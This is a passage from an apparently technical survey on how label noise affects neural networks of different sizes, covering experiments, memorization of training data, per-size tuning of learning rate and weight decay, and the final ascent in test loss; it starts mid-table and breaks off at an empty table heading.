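| 9% | 330 | 128 | 300 | 1.1 | 63.4% |
| 23% | 195 | 256 | 150 | 0.33 | 57.6% |
| 33% | 225 | 256 | 150 | 0.38 | 57.2% |
| 50% | 150 | 512 | 75 | 0.13 | 45.9% |

Accuracy fell most where the number of correct exposures halved, and it hardly changed between 23% and 33% noise, where that number stayed the same. Much of the apparent harm from noise on ImageNet-100 may therefore come from shorter training. ImageNet-10 is better evidence, because its batch size stayed at 128 up to 33% noise. Its training got longer, yet accuracy still fell from 62.3% to 54.6%. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so both figures have a standard error of about 2 points.

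It is also unclear whether the wrong labels on ImageNet stayed fixed. Peng and Jin describe their noise as dynamic, which suggests that they redrew the labels. But in the fixed-budget run with 50% wrong labels, training accuracy was 66.9%, well above the 50% ceiling for redrawn labels. Either the labels were fixed and the network memorized some of the wrong ones, or they measured training accuracy against the original labels.

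The kind of error mattered most at the highest noise rate. On CIFAR-10, Peng and Jin compared random wrong labels with a systematic error that always relabeled a given class as the same other class. With a third of the labels wrong, a ResNet-18 reached 89.2% accuracy under random noise and 88.0% under systematic noise. With half of them wrong, it reached 85.4% under random noise and 40.7% under systematic noise. At 50%, the systematic error makes the wrong label as common as the right one, so the labels no longer show which class is correct.

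### Repeated text with redrawn noise

Peng and Jin also trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on about 9 billion tokens of web text. They replaced tokens only in the prediction targets, leaving the input text intact, so this was label noise in the strict sense. With half of the target tokens wrong, test loss rose from 2.87 to 3.59.

Both runs went over the text many times, but the errors in the noisy run changed between passes. The clean run made 600,000 updates with 491,520 tokens each, or about 33 passes. The noisy run made 66 passes, and the program drew new random tokens each time it loaded a batch. Each position therefore appeared about 33 times with the correct token and 33 times with random tokens, which rarely repeated because the vocabulary had 50,257 tokens.

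Nearly all of the increase in loss reflects lower confidence. With half the targets random, the best prediction halves the probability of every plausible next token, which raises the loss by ln 2 ≈ 0.69, close to the observed increase of 0.72. In a fixed-budget version, test loss rose by 0.79 to 3.65. Redrawn noise therefore seems to have done little to damage the model's ranking of likely next tokens, although the probabilities it gave them became much too low.

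Peng and Jin, too, changed the training recipe as the noise increased. Training with the usual batch size failed to converge at the higher noise rates, so they doubled the batch size when a third of the targets were wrong and multiplied it by 12 when half were. The noisiest model was trained for only 100,000 updates. They therefore measured the robustness of a training procedure adapted to the noise, and a team that kept the original batch size might have concluded that GPT-2 cannot learn from such data at all. Because Peng and Jin used only one size of GPT-2 and one size of ViT, their results do not show whether larger models need less adaptation.

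### Small datasets and the number of updates

When the number of epochs is fixed, a smaller dataset also means fewer updates. Khan and Misri (2026) measured this effect in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, using Laya, a pretrained text classifier with about 395 million parameters that chooses among named options. A language model wrote the 2,818 training examples and their labels. When trained for four epochs on the smallest subset, which had 143 examples, Laya received 12 updates and reached 74.3% accuracy. Four epochs on the full set gave 160 updates and 86.9% accuracy.

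To separate the effect of more updates from that of more examples, Khan and Misri trained again on two of the subsets for about 160 updates. With 54 epochs on 143 examples, accuracy rose from 74.3% to 76.2% (p = 0.145). With 20 epochs on 564 examples, it rose from 78.7% to 80.6% (p = 0.130). Neither gain is statistically significant, and a second ordinary four-epoch run on the 564 examples reached 80.9%. The extra updates closed at most a quarter of the gap to the full set, so the number of different examples probably mattered more. The control also raised the number of passes over each label from 4 to as many as 54. Khan and Misri ran it only on clean labels, and the extra passes would give a model more opportunity to memorize wrong ones.

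The noise experiments replaced labels but kept the dataset size and the number of updates constant. Comparing these runs with runs on the clean subsets helps separate the harm done by wrong labels from the harm done by having fewer correct ones.

| Training set | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Updates | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the examples, clean | 1,413 | 0 | 80 | 84.8% |
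| Half of the examples, 20% noise | 1,138 | 275 | 80 | 79.7% |
| Three quarters of the examples, clean | 2,108 | 0 | 120 | 87.0% |
| All examples, clean | 2,818 | 0 | 160 | 86.9% |
| All examples, 10% noise | 2,555 | 263 | 160 | 86.7% |
| All examples, 20% noise | 2,270 | 548 | 160 | 83.5% |
| All examples, 40% noise | 1,715 | 1,103 | 160 | 78.1% |

At 40% noise, the model had more correct labels than on the clean half and twice as many updates, yet its accuracy was 6.7 points lower. The wrong labels themselves must have caused most of the harm. Rolnick and colleagues concluded that losing correct labels is more destructive than gaining wrong ones. The two findings are compatible because more correct labels barely helped Laya, whose accuracy was practically the same with three quarters of the clean examples as with all of them.

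Compared with a clean run on the same examples, 20% symmetric noise lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on the full set and 5.6 points on half of it. Training on the smaller set also used half as many updates, so the difference has at least two possible causes. Every noisy result comes from a single run. At 10% noise, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy is −1.7 to +1.4 points, so a moderate loss remains possible. Replacing 20% of the labels with a commonly confused option lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, more than twice the 3.4-point loss from symmetric noise.

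### Parameters per example

At the same noise rate, a larger dataset has more correct labels but also more wrong ones for a model of the same size to fit. Wen, Teng and Zhang (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, studied when fitting wrong labels does harm. They call overfitting benign if validation performance does not drop while the model fits more of its training data. Overfitting was benign for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, but not for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 500 epochs, whose validation loss rose as it fitted more of the training set.

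Wen and colleagues trace the difference to label errors in ImageNet combined with a low number of parameters per example. ResNet-50 has on the order of ten parameters per ImageNet image, while ResNet-18 has over 200 per CIFAR-10 image. To test the idea mathematically, they analyzed a linear classifier with p parameters, trained on n examples from two classes. Each class forms a cloud of points around its own center, and a share ρ of the labels is wrong. If p/n stays constant and all the labels are correct, the error of the fully trained classifier goes to zero as the dataset grows. With wrong labels, it stays above

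min{0.023, (1/cx)·e^(−cx)}, where x = p/(ρn)

and c is an unknown constant. The quantity x is the number of parameters per wrong label. When it rises, the lower bound falls, so more parameters or fewer wrong labels leave room for harmless overfitting. The bound does not prove that the error actually falls, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters of a linear model may not correspond to those of a neural network. They also proved that with a small enough learning rate, some classifier from the first pass over the data has an error that goes to zero despite the noise.

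They then trained wide ResNets of seven widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels randomly flipped. At the last epoch, wider networks had higher validation accuracy, and added width helped most when the networks were narrow. At the best epoch, accuracy was almost the same at every width. Greater width therefore reduced the harm from late memorization, and early stopping removed most of that advantage.

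Every width was trained on the same number of images, so the wider networks also had more parameters per image. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of absolute size from that of size relative to the data. Varying width and dataset size independently at the same noise rate could separate them. Each combination would need a clean control, because a larger dataset also contains more correct labels. Peng and Jin's ViT had roughly 100 times as many parameters per image on ImageNet-10 as on ImageNet-1000, yet it lost more accuracy on ImageNet-10. A high ratio of parameters to examples does not make up for a shortage of correct labels. The theory of the final ascent in test loss also depends on noise relative to sample size.

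The ratio of dataset size to model size also affects how quickly a network memorizes. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* measured how long small transformers take to fit random labels. If f is the information in the labels divided by the model's estimated capacity, the number of epochs was approximately

12 × e^(11.1f)

for values of f between 0.02 and 0.51. A model whose labels take up 20% of its capacity needs about 111 epochs, and one with twice the capacity needs about 37. Doubling both the dataset and the model's capacity leaves the number of epochs unchanged. The same two model sizes can thus be at similar stages of memorization on a small dataset and at very different stages on a large one.

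Attri and Guth found the opposite effect of dataset size in a wide convolutional network. With n randomly labeled images, the network needed about 35 + 75,000/n epochs to reach 95% training accuracy, or 59 epochs for 3,125 images and 36 for 50,000. This is partly because an epoch on the larger set contains 16 times as many updates. But larger datasets still needed fewer epochs when Attri and Guth increased the batch size and learning rate to keep the updates per epoch roughly constant. The network may have had so much spare capacity that the extra labels barely slowed it down. Training even a single network for the same number of epochs on different datasets therefore does not guarantee equal memorization.

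### A rough estimate of storage

The amount of information in the wrong labels gives a rough idea of how many parameters a network needs to memorize them. Suppose 10,000 of 50,000 images in ten classes have wrong labels, and the network already knows the true class of every image. It then has to store which images are mislabeled and which of the nine wrong classes each one has. *Déjà Vu* (2018), a study of memorization in convolutional networks, gives the number of bits needed to mark n images out of N as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible selections. The total is

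log₂(50,000 choose 10,000) + 10,000 × log₂ 9 ≈ 36,100 + 31,700 = 67,800 bits.

This information would fit into about 19,000 parameters at the roughly 3.6 bits per parameter that *How much do language models memorize?* measured. It would take about 86,000 at the 0.785 bits per parameter from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*

The estimate depends mainly on the number of wrong labels. Adding 10,000 wrongly labeled images to 50,000 clean ones, instead of replacing labels, lowers the noise rate from 20% to 17% but raises the estimate slightly, to about 70,700 bits. With 500,000 images and 20% noise, the network would have to store ten times as much as with 50,000. By either measurement, a model with 100,000 parameters would have enough storage for the smaller dataset but not the larger one, and a model with 10 million would have enough for both.

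Actual networks can need far more parameters. At the same noise rate on CIFAR-10, Gamba and colleagues found interpolation thresholds of about 90,000 parameters for simple convolutional networks and 900,000 for ResNet-18s, which are about 5 and 50 times the lower estimate. One reason is that the calculation leaves out the parameters needed to recognize the true classes, including unusual but correctly labeled images that the network may have to memorize. The ResNets were also trained with data augmentation, which makes labels harder to fit.

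The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter also comes from language models trained for very long, with a million updates of 2,048 sequences each. A convolutional network trained on photographs for 200 epochs may store far fewer bits per parameter. The storage estimate can therefore identify networks that are almost certainly too small to memorize their wrong labels, but finding out whether a larger network has memorized them requires measuring its training error.

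## Learning rate and regularization across sizes

A comparison between model sizes is unfair if the training settings suit one size better than another, even when every size gets the same data and number of epochs. The most important settings here are the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, and the strength of the regularization, usually weight decay. Researchers can use a fixed recipe, with the same learning rate, regularization, schedule and number of epochs for every size, or per-size tuning, where they search for good settings separately for each size.

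These two methods answer different questions. Let E(n, w, θ) be the expected test error of a network of width w trained on n examples with settings θ. A fixed recipe compares two widths at a single θ. Per-size tuning compares the lowest error that each width can reach:

min over θ of E(n, w, θ), against min over θ of E(n, w′, θ).

*More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* (Simon, Karkada and colleagues, 2023) describes a common observation in deep learning that wider networks virtually always perform better as long as researchers tune them properly. This observation doesn't cover experiments that use the same settings for every width, as many label-noise experiments do.

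### How a fixed recipe favors one size

In this invented example, a small and a large network train on the same noisy labels at five learning rates.

| Learning rate (invented numbers) | Small network: test error | Large network: test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 27% | 20% |
| 0.001 | 24% | 19% |
| 0.002 | 22% | 21% |
| 0.004 | 21% | 25% |
| 0.008 | 23% | 34% |

A team that fixes the learning rate at 0.004, perhaps because earlier work on the small network used it, finds the small network better by 4 points. A team that fixes it at 0.001 finds the large network better by 5 points. When each network uses its own best rate, the large one is better by 2 points.

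The best learning rate is lower for the large network because a wider network's output usually moves further per step, making training unstable at rates that still work for the small one. The effect of weight decay also depends on network size. In Liu and Lu's work on modular arithmetic, the same weight decay value could leave some of the noise unfitted in a narrow network while a wide one fitted all of it.

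The best settings can also change with the noise rate. Rolnick and colleagues generally needed lower learning rates at higher noise. A recipe tuned on clean labels may therefore remain nearly optimal under noise for one model size but not for another. Retuning at each noise rate solves this problem, but the noisy run and its clean control then use different recipes, and the drop between them measures the harm that remains after retuning. This drop and the one measured with a fixed recipe are both useful, but they are not interchangeable.

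### Unequal search effort

Tuning each size separately can also bias the comparison, because the size searched more thoroughly tends to look better. Suppose the team in the example tries all five rates for the small network but, to save computing time, trains the large one only at 0.004. It reports 21% against 25%, and can truthfully say it tuned the small network and used a standard setting for the large one.

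Giving two networks the same number of trials does not guarantee a fair search. Suppose a team tries learning rates of 0.002, 0.004 and 0.008 on a small network and a large one, and both reach 21%. The search covers the small network's best rate but not the large one's. A sign of this problem is that the large network does best at the lowest rate tried, which suggests that an even lower rate would be better. In a fair search, the range is extended for each size until the results get worse in both directions.

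The model size with more tuning trials is also likely to get a higher best score by chance. Suppose that all settings are equally good and that scores from repeated runs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of 20 runs will then score about 0.9 points above the average, and the best of five about 0.6 points above it, while a single run has no expected gain. Retraining the chosen setting from new random starts and testing it on separate data removes this chance gain, but not the real advantage of having found better settings.

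Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, faced the same problem when they compared methods for preventing language models from memorizing private text, because they tried more settings for some methods than for others. Where they had several runs of a setting, they averaged them, which they say removes the advantage that a larger search gains from random variation. With three runs per setting, averaging would reduce that advantage by about 42%, since the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of √3. They also searched each method's setting over a wide range, from values that had little effect to the strongest value used in earlier publications. When comparing model sizes, covering the full range for every size is a better standard than running an equal number of trials.

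Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Regularization-wise double descent*, found that a model's error can fall, rise and fall again as the strength of the penalty on its weights changes. A team that raises weight decay until the error starts to rise may therefore stop at the first of two minima. If the second minimum is lower for only one of the sizes being compared, stopping at the first distorts the comparison. Wrong validation labels can also distort the choice of settings in the same way as the choice of epoch.

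### Transferring a learning rate across widths

A full search at every size takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for rules that convert a good learning rate for a narrow network into one for a wide network. In 2022, Greg Yang and colleagues proposed a set of such rules called maximal update parametrization. The main rule has a simple rationale for Adam, an optimizer that changes every weight by roughly the learning rate η, regardless of the gradient's size.

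Consider one neuron that receives n inputs h₁, …, hₙ and computes the sum of wᵢhᵢ. For a single example, the gradient for each weight is proportional to its input, so all n changes push the sum in the same direction. One step therefore changes the sum by about

η × (|h₁| + … + |hₙ|),

which grows in proportion to n if the typical size of an input stays the same. Doubling the width doubles the change, and halving the learning rate restores it. If a rate of 0.002 works well at a width of 256, the rule suggests 0.0005 at a width of 1,024. Layers that read the raw input keep their original rate, because their number of inputs does not grow with width. The full method also adjusts the initial weights and the output layer.

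This rule is a compromise between a fixed recipe and per-size tuning. Each width gets a different learning rate, but the team searches only once, so no size is tuned more thoroughly than another. Attri and Guth used rescaled rates of this kind for their convolutional networks. However, the derivation covers only width. It does not cover how weight decay or the number of epochs should change, or the effect of wrong labels. If noise lowers the best learning rate by a different factor at each width, a rate transferred from a narrow network will be wrong for a wide one. Trying half and twice the transferred rate at the largest width would reveal a large error.

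### Private text at three model sizes

Experiments by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues show how much a conclusion about model size can depend on the learning rate. The researchers took Pythia language models, which come in many sizes, and fine-tuned them, meaning they trained the already trained models further on smaller datasets. One dataset consisted of student essays containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details. The researchers split about 6,500 essays into two halves, trained a model on one half, and tested whether it gave higher scores to private details from its training essays than to those from unseen essays. Their measure is 0 when the scores do not separate the two groups and 1 when they separate them perfectly.

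These results measure how much models memorize, not how much accuracy they lose through wrong labels. A phone number resembles a wrong label in that no general rule predicts it, so a model can only memorize it. But the phone number is the correct continuation of the text, so memorizing it does not teach the model a wrong answer.

The paper makes three statements about size that seem hard to reconcile, but the results in its appendix show that they refer to different sets of runs. On the essays, the largest model memorized most when all sizes shared a learning rate and least when the researchers lowered its rate. When training stopped at the lowest validation loss, size had no consistent effect.

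| Data and learning rates | Memorization at the lowest validation loss |
|---|---|
| Essays, with one rate for all sizes (0.00001, 0.00005 or 0.0001) | The 1-billion-parameter model memorized most at each rate, and the 160-million model usually least |
| Essays, with 0.0001 for the 70- and 160-million models and 0.00001 for the 1-billion model | The 1-billion model memorized less than the 70-million model |
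| 20 medical cases, with one recipe for all sizes | The measure rose from about 0.3 at 70 million parameters to about 0.8 from 410 million on |
| Job applicants' reference numbers, with one recipe for all sizes | The measure was about 0.25 at 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters |

"No consistent effect" means that no single ordering of the sizes holds across datasets and learning rates, though size could still make a difference within individual datasets or at individual rates. On the essays, the largest model ranked first at every shared rate, although the middle-sized one did not fit the trend. The medical results point in the same direction, but they come from 20 training cases and one run per size, and random variation alone could produce a value of about 0.26.

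Ustaomeroglu and colleagues point out that the second row of the table compares learning rates as much as sizes. Only the largest model got the lower rate, so the rate was not fully tuned for each size. Loss on held-out text was worse at higher rates in all their datasets, so tuning on that loss would probably have lowered the small models' rates too. At the shared rate of 0.00001, the largest model still memorized the most. Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model is four times as wide as the 70-million one, so under the transfer rule for width, the rate would be divided by four, but they divided it by ten. The experiments do not show which model would memorize more if the large one were trained at a quarter of the small one's rate.

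Learning rate affected memorization much more regularly than size did. Memorization rose with the rate in 14 of the 15 series of experiments in which only the rate changed. On the medical cases, models trained at higher rates had memorized more even at the same training loss, so the effect was not simply due to more training. After training loss had fallen to nearly zero in every run, models trained at the smallest and largest rates still differed by 0.3 to 0.4 on a measure based on the probability that the model gives to the private detail. Comparing sizes at equal training loss therefore also requires matched or properly transferred learning rates.

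The apparent effect of the learning rate depends on the measure. A higher rate makes a model assign higher probability to everything in its training data, including private details. To cancel this general rise, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also compared each model with a reference model trained at the same rate on the other half of the data. Studies of label noise similarly compare a noisy run with its clean control. By this measure, the gap on the medical cases at equal training loss shrank to about 0.1 for the 160-million-parameter model and half that for the 70-million-parameter model.

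The effect of the stopping rule also depended on model size. On the essays, the 70-million-parameter model reached its lowest validation loss between the fourth and eighth epochs, and the 1-billion-parameter model after the first or second. In both runs of the larger model, validation loss after the first and second epochs differed by less than 0.02, but memorization differed by about a factor of two. A slightly different validation set could therefore have changed the apparent effect of size considerably.

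### A 405-billion-parameter model that memorized more slowly

Shared settings may also explain an odd result at a much larger scale. In 2025, a team that had built software for training very large models on supercomputers further trained Meta's Llama language models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles. The team divided the articles into groups of 200, kept one group aside as a control, and trained on each of the others for one, four or six passes. An article counted as memorized if the model, given the beginning, reproduced the last 50 tokens exactly.

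Models with up to 13 billion parameters memorized fewer than 1% of the articles on average, even after six passes. Two 70-billion-parameter models memorized about 5% after one pass, and 47% and 67% after six. The 405-billion-parameter model gained memorized articles more slowly than the 70-billion models, so the rate of memorization did not simply increase with size. However, the 405-billion model had already memorized more than 10% of the control articles during its original training.

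The researchers suspected that the largest model memorized more slowly because they had used the same training settings for all sizes. Every model trained with a peak learning rate of 0.0003 and a batch size of 128. They did not test this explanation by changing the largest model's learning rate, and they trained that model only once. Its slower memorization is therefore weak evidence that very large models resist memorization, and equally weak evidence about which learning rate would have suited it. It is also unclear whether the shared rate was too low or too high for it. A rate that is too low makes a model retain less of each example, as happened with the essays, but Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also found that, when they trained on one example at a time, very large steps damaged the model before it memorized more.

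### The final ascent

Regularization raises the same issue in research on the final ascent, a rise in test loss at the largest widths. In *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) described this pattern in networks trained on noisy labels. As width increases, test loss either falls and then rises, or goes through the usual double descent and then rises again. In both cases a network of intermediate width does best, which seems to contradict the view that a wide enough network recovers from label noise.

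They explain the pattern with a linear model that can be solved exactly. Each input x has d independent features, and its label is y = xᵀθ + ε, where θ is the true rule and ε is random noise with variance σ². The network has two layers. The first multiplies the input by a fixed random matrix W to produce p features, so p is the width. Training adjusts only the second layer's weights β, using ridge regression, which minimizes the squared error on the training labels plus a penalty λ‖β‖² that plays the role of weight decay.

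The result holds when the number of examples n, the dimension d and the width p all become very large, with n growing faster than d. It uses three quantities:

- γ = p/d, the width relative to the input dimension
- λ₀ = λ/(n/d), the penalty relative to the number of examples per dimension
- κ = σ²/(n/d), the noise relative to the number of examples per dimension

The expected test error is the sum of a squared bias, a variance that exists even with clean labels, and a variance due to label noise. Xue and colleagues proved that the last term equals

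(κ/2) × [γ + 2λ₀ + 1 − (γ² + (3λ₀ − 2)γ + 2λ₀² + 3λ₀ + 1)/S],

where S = √(γ² + (2λ₀ − 2)γ + λ₀² + 2λ₀ + 1).

With λ₀ = 0.1 and γ = 1, S is 0.640 and the noise variance is (κ/2) × (2.2 − 0.62/0.640) = 0.62κ. With the same λ₀ and γ = 10, S is 9.122 and the noise variance is (κ/2) × (11.2 − 84.32/9.122) = 0.98κ. Widening the network tenfold therefore increases the noise variance in the predictions by about 60%. The variance approaches κ as the width goes to infinity.

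As width grows, the bias falls, while the clean variance rises and then falls. These two terms dominate when κ is small, so the widest network is best. When κ is large, the noise variance, which grows with width, outweighs them, and total error is lowest at an intermediate width. Because κ is the noise divided by the number of examples per dimension, adding data at the same noise level reduces the rise in error at large widths.

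The theorem assumes many examples per dimension, so Xue and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 dimensions and 20 to 400 examples. With λ = 0.2, the final ascent was clear with 50 or more examples. With 20 examples, the noise variance rose and then fell with width, which rules out a final ascent.

### The final ascent in neural networks

Xue and colleagues then trained two-layer networks on MNIST and ResNet-34s on CIFAR-10, with symmetric noise and squared-error loss. With 20% noise on CIFAR-10, test loss followed the usual double descent when weight decay was 0.0005 but showed a final ascent when it was 0.001. The researchers trained each of these networks on only 10,000 images because they had split CIFAR-10 into five parts to measure variance. In the theory, a smaller dataset makes the ascent more likely, and the experiments were consistent with this. On MNIST with 60% noise, test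 loss rose at the largest widths when the researchers used a twentieth of the data but not when they used half.

On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, with the more common cross-entropy loss and a weight decay of 0.0005, the final ascent was absent at 40% symmetric noise but appeared at 30% class-dependent noise, which mislabeled trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes, deer as horses, and cats and dogs as each other. The class-dependent noise may have been harsher than its rate suggests, because it affected only five of the ten classes. The paper defines the noise level as the share of all training examples with wrong labels. If the paper applies this definition literally, 60% of the labels in the five affected classes were wrong, and a network that learned the most common label for each class would misclassify every example in those classes.

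Training methods designed for noisy labels did not remove the final ascent. With Liu and colleagues' early-learning regularization, which pulls a network towards its own earlier predictions, the ascent appeared at 40% symmetric noise on the full dataset, whereas without it the ascent did not appear at 60% noise even on a fifth of the data. Xue and colleagues conclude that stronger weight decay and robust training methods both make the ascent worse, because they lower test loss more for networks of intermediate width than for wide ones.

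Xue and colleagues list one learning rate and one weight decay for all widths in each experiment, and do not report tuning either for each width. For example, the ResNets started with a learning rate of 0.1 at every width, or 0.02 with early-learning regularization, whose strength also stayed the same. The results therefore show that wider networks can do worse under the same regularization, but not whether they would still do worse if regularization were tuned for each width.

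### When every width gets its best penalty

Xue and colleagues note that work from 2020 showed that choosing the best regularization for each width can remove the peak of the double-descent curve. The proof covered certain linear models whose input features all have the same variance. In those models, test error with tuned regularization never rises with model size. Experiments suggested that tuned regularization can also reduce double descent in neural networks.

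Simon and colleagues extended this result to inputs and tasks of any structure. They studied random feature regression, in which a network's first layer stays random and only the last layer learns. Xue and colleagues' two-layer model is a special case. With the best ridge penalty at every width, test error falls steadily as the number of features grows, so an infinitely wide model is best. The result allows for label noise. It relies on replacing the random features with Gaussian ones of the same variance, and they checked this approximation against experiments on real data.

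A short calculation for Xue and colleagues' model reconciles this with the final ascent. The two appear to conflict because the widest model is best under one theory and an intermediate width is best under the other. The calculation does not come from any of the cited papers and does not establish anything about deep networks.

Let X be the matrix of training inputs, with one column per example. The network's prediction for x is xᵀWᵀβ, so its effective weights on the raw input are Wᵀβ. Solving the ridge regression gives

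Wᵀβ = WᵀWX(XᵀWᵀWX + λI)⁻¹y.

When the network is much wider than the input, the random entries of W average out and WᵀW is approximately γI. Substituting this and dividing by γ gives

Wᵀβ ≈ X(XᵀX + (λ/γ)I)⁻¹y.

This is the solution of ordinary ridge regression on the raw inputs with a penalty of λ/γ. A wide network can produce the same output with many small weights instead of a few large ones, which makes the sum of squared weights smaller. If λ stays fixed, the effective penalty therefore shrinks as the network widens and reaches zero at infinite width.

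In Xue and colleagues' setup, the entries of θ are independent with variance 1, and the noise has variance σ². Ridge regression on the raw inputs with a penalty of σ² then gives the Bayes-optimal estimate of θ, meaning that no method using the same data and assumptions can have a lower expected squared error. The infinitely wide network computes exactly this estimate when λ/γ = σ². Its best penalty is therefore λ = γσ², and with that penalty no network of finite width can have a lower expected error.

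The cost of leaving λ fixed can be calculated too. In the limit of the theorem, the expected test error is the average of

(λ₀² + κv²)/(λ₀ + v)²

over the eigenvalues v of WᵀW, which measure how strongly the random layer amplifies each direction of the input. Each term is smallest when λ₀ = κv. In a very wide network, all the eigenvalues are close to γ, so λ₀ = κγ is nearly right for every direction. At γ = 1, they range from 0 to 4, and any single penalty is too strong for some directions and too weak for others. The following table gives calculated errors for κ = 0.64, a noise level that Xue and colleagues also use in their plots.

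| Width γ | Error with λ₀ = 0.1 at every width | Best λ₀ for this width | Error with the best λ₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 5.9 | 0.40 |
| Infinite | 0.64 | 0.64γ | 0.39 |

With a fixed penalty, the error reaches a minimum of about 0.52 near γ = 1.3 and then rises (the final ascent), but it keeps falling when the best penalty is used for each width. At γ = 10, the best penalty is 59 times the fixed one, so a search that stopped at ten times the fixed value would choose too weak a penalty and underestimate how well the wide network can do.

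The calculation also explains the surprising finding that stronger regularization makes the final ascent worse. With no penalty, the noise variance is κ at every width above γ = 1, so there is no ascent. A moderate fixed penalty suppresses noise at intermediate widths, but its effect fades as the network widens, and the error climbs back towards κ. The ascent appears because the penalty helps intermediate networks more than wide ones, rather than harming the wide ones.

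Simon and colleagues avoid this fading by defining the penalty as a constant δ times the number of features, so a fixed δ gives the same effective penalty on the raw inputs at every width. A paper whose formula leaves out the width could also report "the same regularization at every width", even though its effective penalty fades as width grows.

### Evidence from sparse networks

Deep networks may not follow the linear model. In a ResNet, normalization layers rescale the output of most layers, so shrinking a layer's weights hardly changes what the network computes. Weight decay therefore acts partly by changing the effective learning rate. There is also direct evidence that tuning weight decay does not achieve everything a smaller network can.

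This evidence comes from experiments on density, the share of a network's weights that training may change. Xue and colleagues chose weights at random and kept them at zero throughout training, which reduces the number of trainable parameters without changing the width. For a linear model with one more random layer, they proved that reducing the density to α has exactly the same effect as raising the regularization penalty from λ₀ to λ₀/α. If neural networks behaved like this model, tuning the density could do no better than tuning the weight decay.

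One study trained a ResNet-34 with a base width of 16 on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise. One series of runs raised weight decay from 0.0005 at full density, and the other lowered density by removing weights at random, with weight decay held at 0.0005. Test loss fell and then rose in both series, but it reached a lower minimum when density was varied. Removing weights at random therefore helped in a way that stronger weight decay did not. The comparison covers only one width, and the study does not report adjusting the learning rate in either series, so a joint search over learning rate and weight decay might have closed the gap.

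An intermediate density was also best on car photographs with wrong labels from web searches. The researchers trained an InceptionResNet-v2, a large convolutional network, at nominal noise rates of 40% and 80%. Because many of the mislabeled images were no longer available, the actual rates were 29% and 71%. At both rates, some reduction in density lowered test loss. Weight decay was fixed at 0.00001, one-fiftieth of the value in most of the CIFAR-10 experiments, so reducing density may have helped partly by providing regularization that the full network lacked.

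Other density results fit the linear calculation better. When Xue and colleagues varied width and density together, wide networks with very few trainable weights had the lowest test loss. In the linear model, the effective penalty of a wide, sparse network is λ/(αγ), so lowering the density as the width grows keeps the penalty from shrinking. With λ₀ = 0.05 and κ = 0.64, the best density at γ = 10 would be 0.05/(0.64 × 10), or roughly 0.8%. On this reading, the networks needed more regularization as they grew, and width itself was not harmful.

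An experiment could separate the two explanations by training every width at one noise rate with a wide range of weight decays and learning rates. The best combination for each width would be chosen on clean validation labels. If test loss still rose at the largest widths, weakening regularization could not be the whole cause. If the rise disappeared, it would be a result of using the same weight decay and learning rate at every width, as it is in the linear model.

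## Comparisons between pretrained language models

Tuning every model size properly doesn't remove confounds from pretraining. Published language models of different sizes often had very different pretraining, so when several are fine-tuned on the same noisy labels, any difference in robustness may come from pretraining or other differences between the models, not just from size.

Larger models aren't always pretrained on more data. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-1.5B, pretrained on 18 trillion tokens, with Llama-3.2-3B, pretrained on 9 trillion, so the smaller model had four times as many tokens per parameter. Pretraining also determines how much a model knows about the task and whether it has seen the test questions. Model families differ in architecture too.

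The fine-tuning method often changes with size as well. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory, so teams often freeze the weights of a larger model and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. The most common kind, LoRA, trains a d × r matrix and an r × k matrix and adds their product to a frozen d × k weight matrix, where r is the adapter's rank. This trains r(d + k) numbers instead of dk, or about 262,000 instead of 16.8 million for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 32. QLoRA also quantizes the frozen weights, storing them at lower precision. Rank and learning rate can then also differ between sizes.

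### Why prior knowledge looks like robustness

A model that can already do the task has little to learn from the labels, so wrong labels may do it little harm. Suppose two models train on 10,000 reviews labeled positive or negative, with 40% of the labels flipped. By the rule for effective sample size, these are equivalent to about 10,000 × (1 − 0.8)² = 400 correct labels. If one model has already learned to distinguish favorable from unfavorable reviews in pretraining, fine-tuning only has to connect that distinction to two output words, and 50 correct labels might be enough. A model that has to learn the distinction itself might need 5,000. The noise would then do much more harm to the second model and almost none to the first, even if a single wrong label affected both in the same way.

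A larger model's greater knowledge is a confound if its developers trained it on more or better text than the smaller model. If the larger model learned more from the same text, its knowledge is one of the ways in which size produces robustness.

A model's score before fine-tuning helps reveal the problem. In an invented example, a large model scores 90% before fine-tuning, 95% after training on clean labels and 92% after training on noisy ones. A small model scores 55%, 90% and 75%. Noise lowers the large model's score by 3 points and the small model's by 15, but it removes 60% of the large model's 5-point gain from clean fine-tuning and 43% of the small model's 35-point gain. Fine-tuning each model on about 400 clean labels is another useful control. If a model does as well after training on those as after training on the 10,000 noisy labels, its robustness probably comes from needing few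 labels.

### Three models and 40% wrong labels

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) combines many of these differences in one comparison. The study fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B, which date from 2019 to 2024, on three tasks with 20%, 30% or 40% wrong targets. For sentiment classification, it flipped the labels of restaurant and business reviews. For question answering, it replaced the correct answer with one from elsewhere in the training data, and for translation into French, it replaced the correct translation with an unrelated French sentence. The table gives the settings and results for sentiment classification. Its adapter sizes are calculated from the models' published dimensions, and its numbers of updates are calculated from three epochs on 10,000 reviews.

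| Sentiment task | GPT-2 | Qwen2-0.5B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
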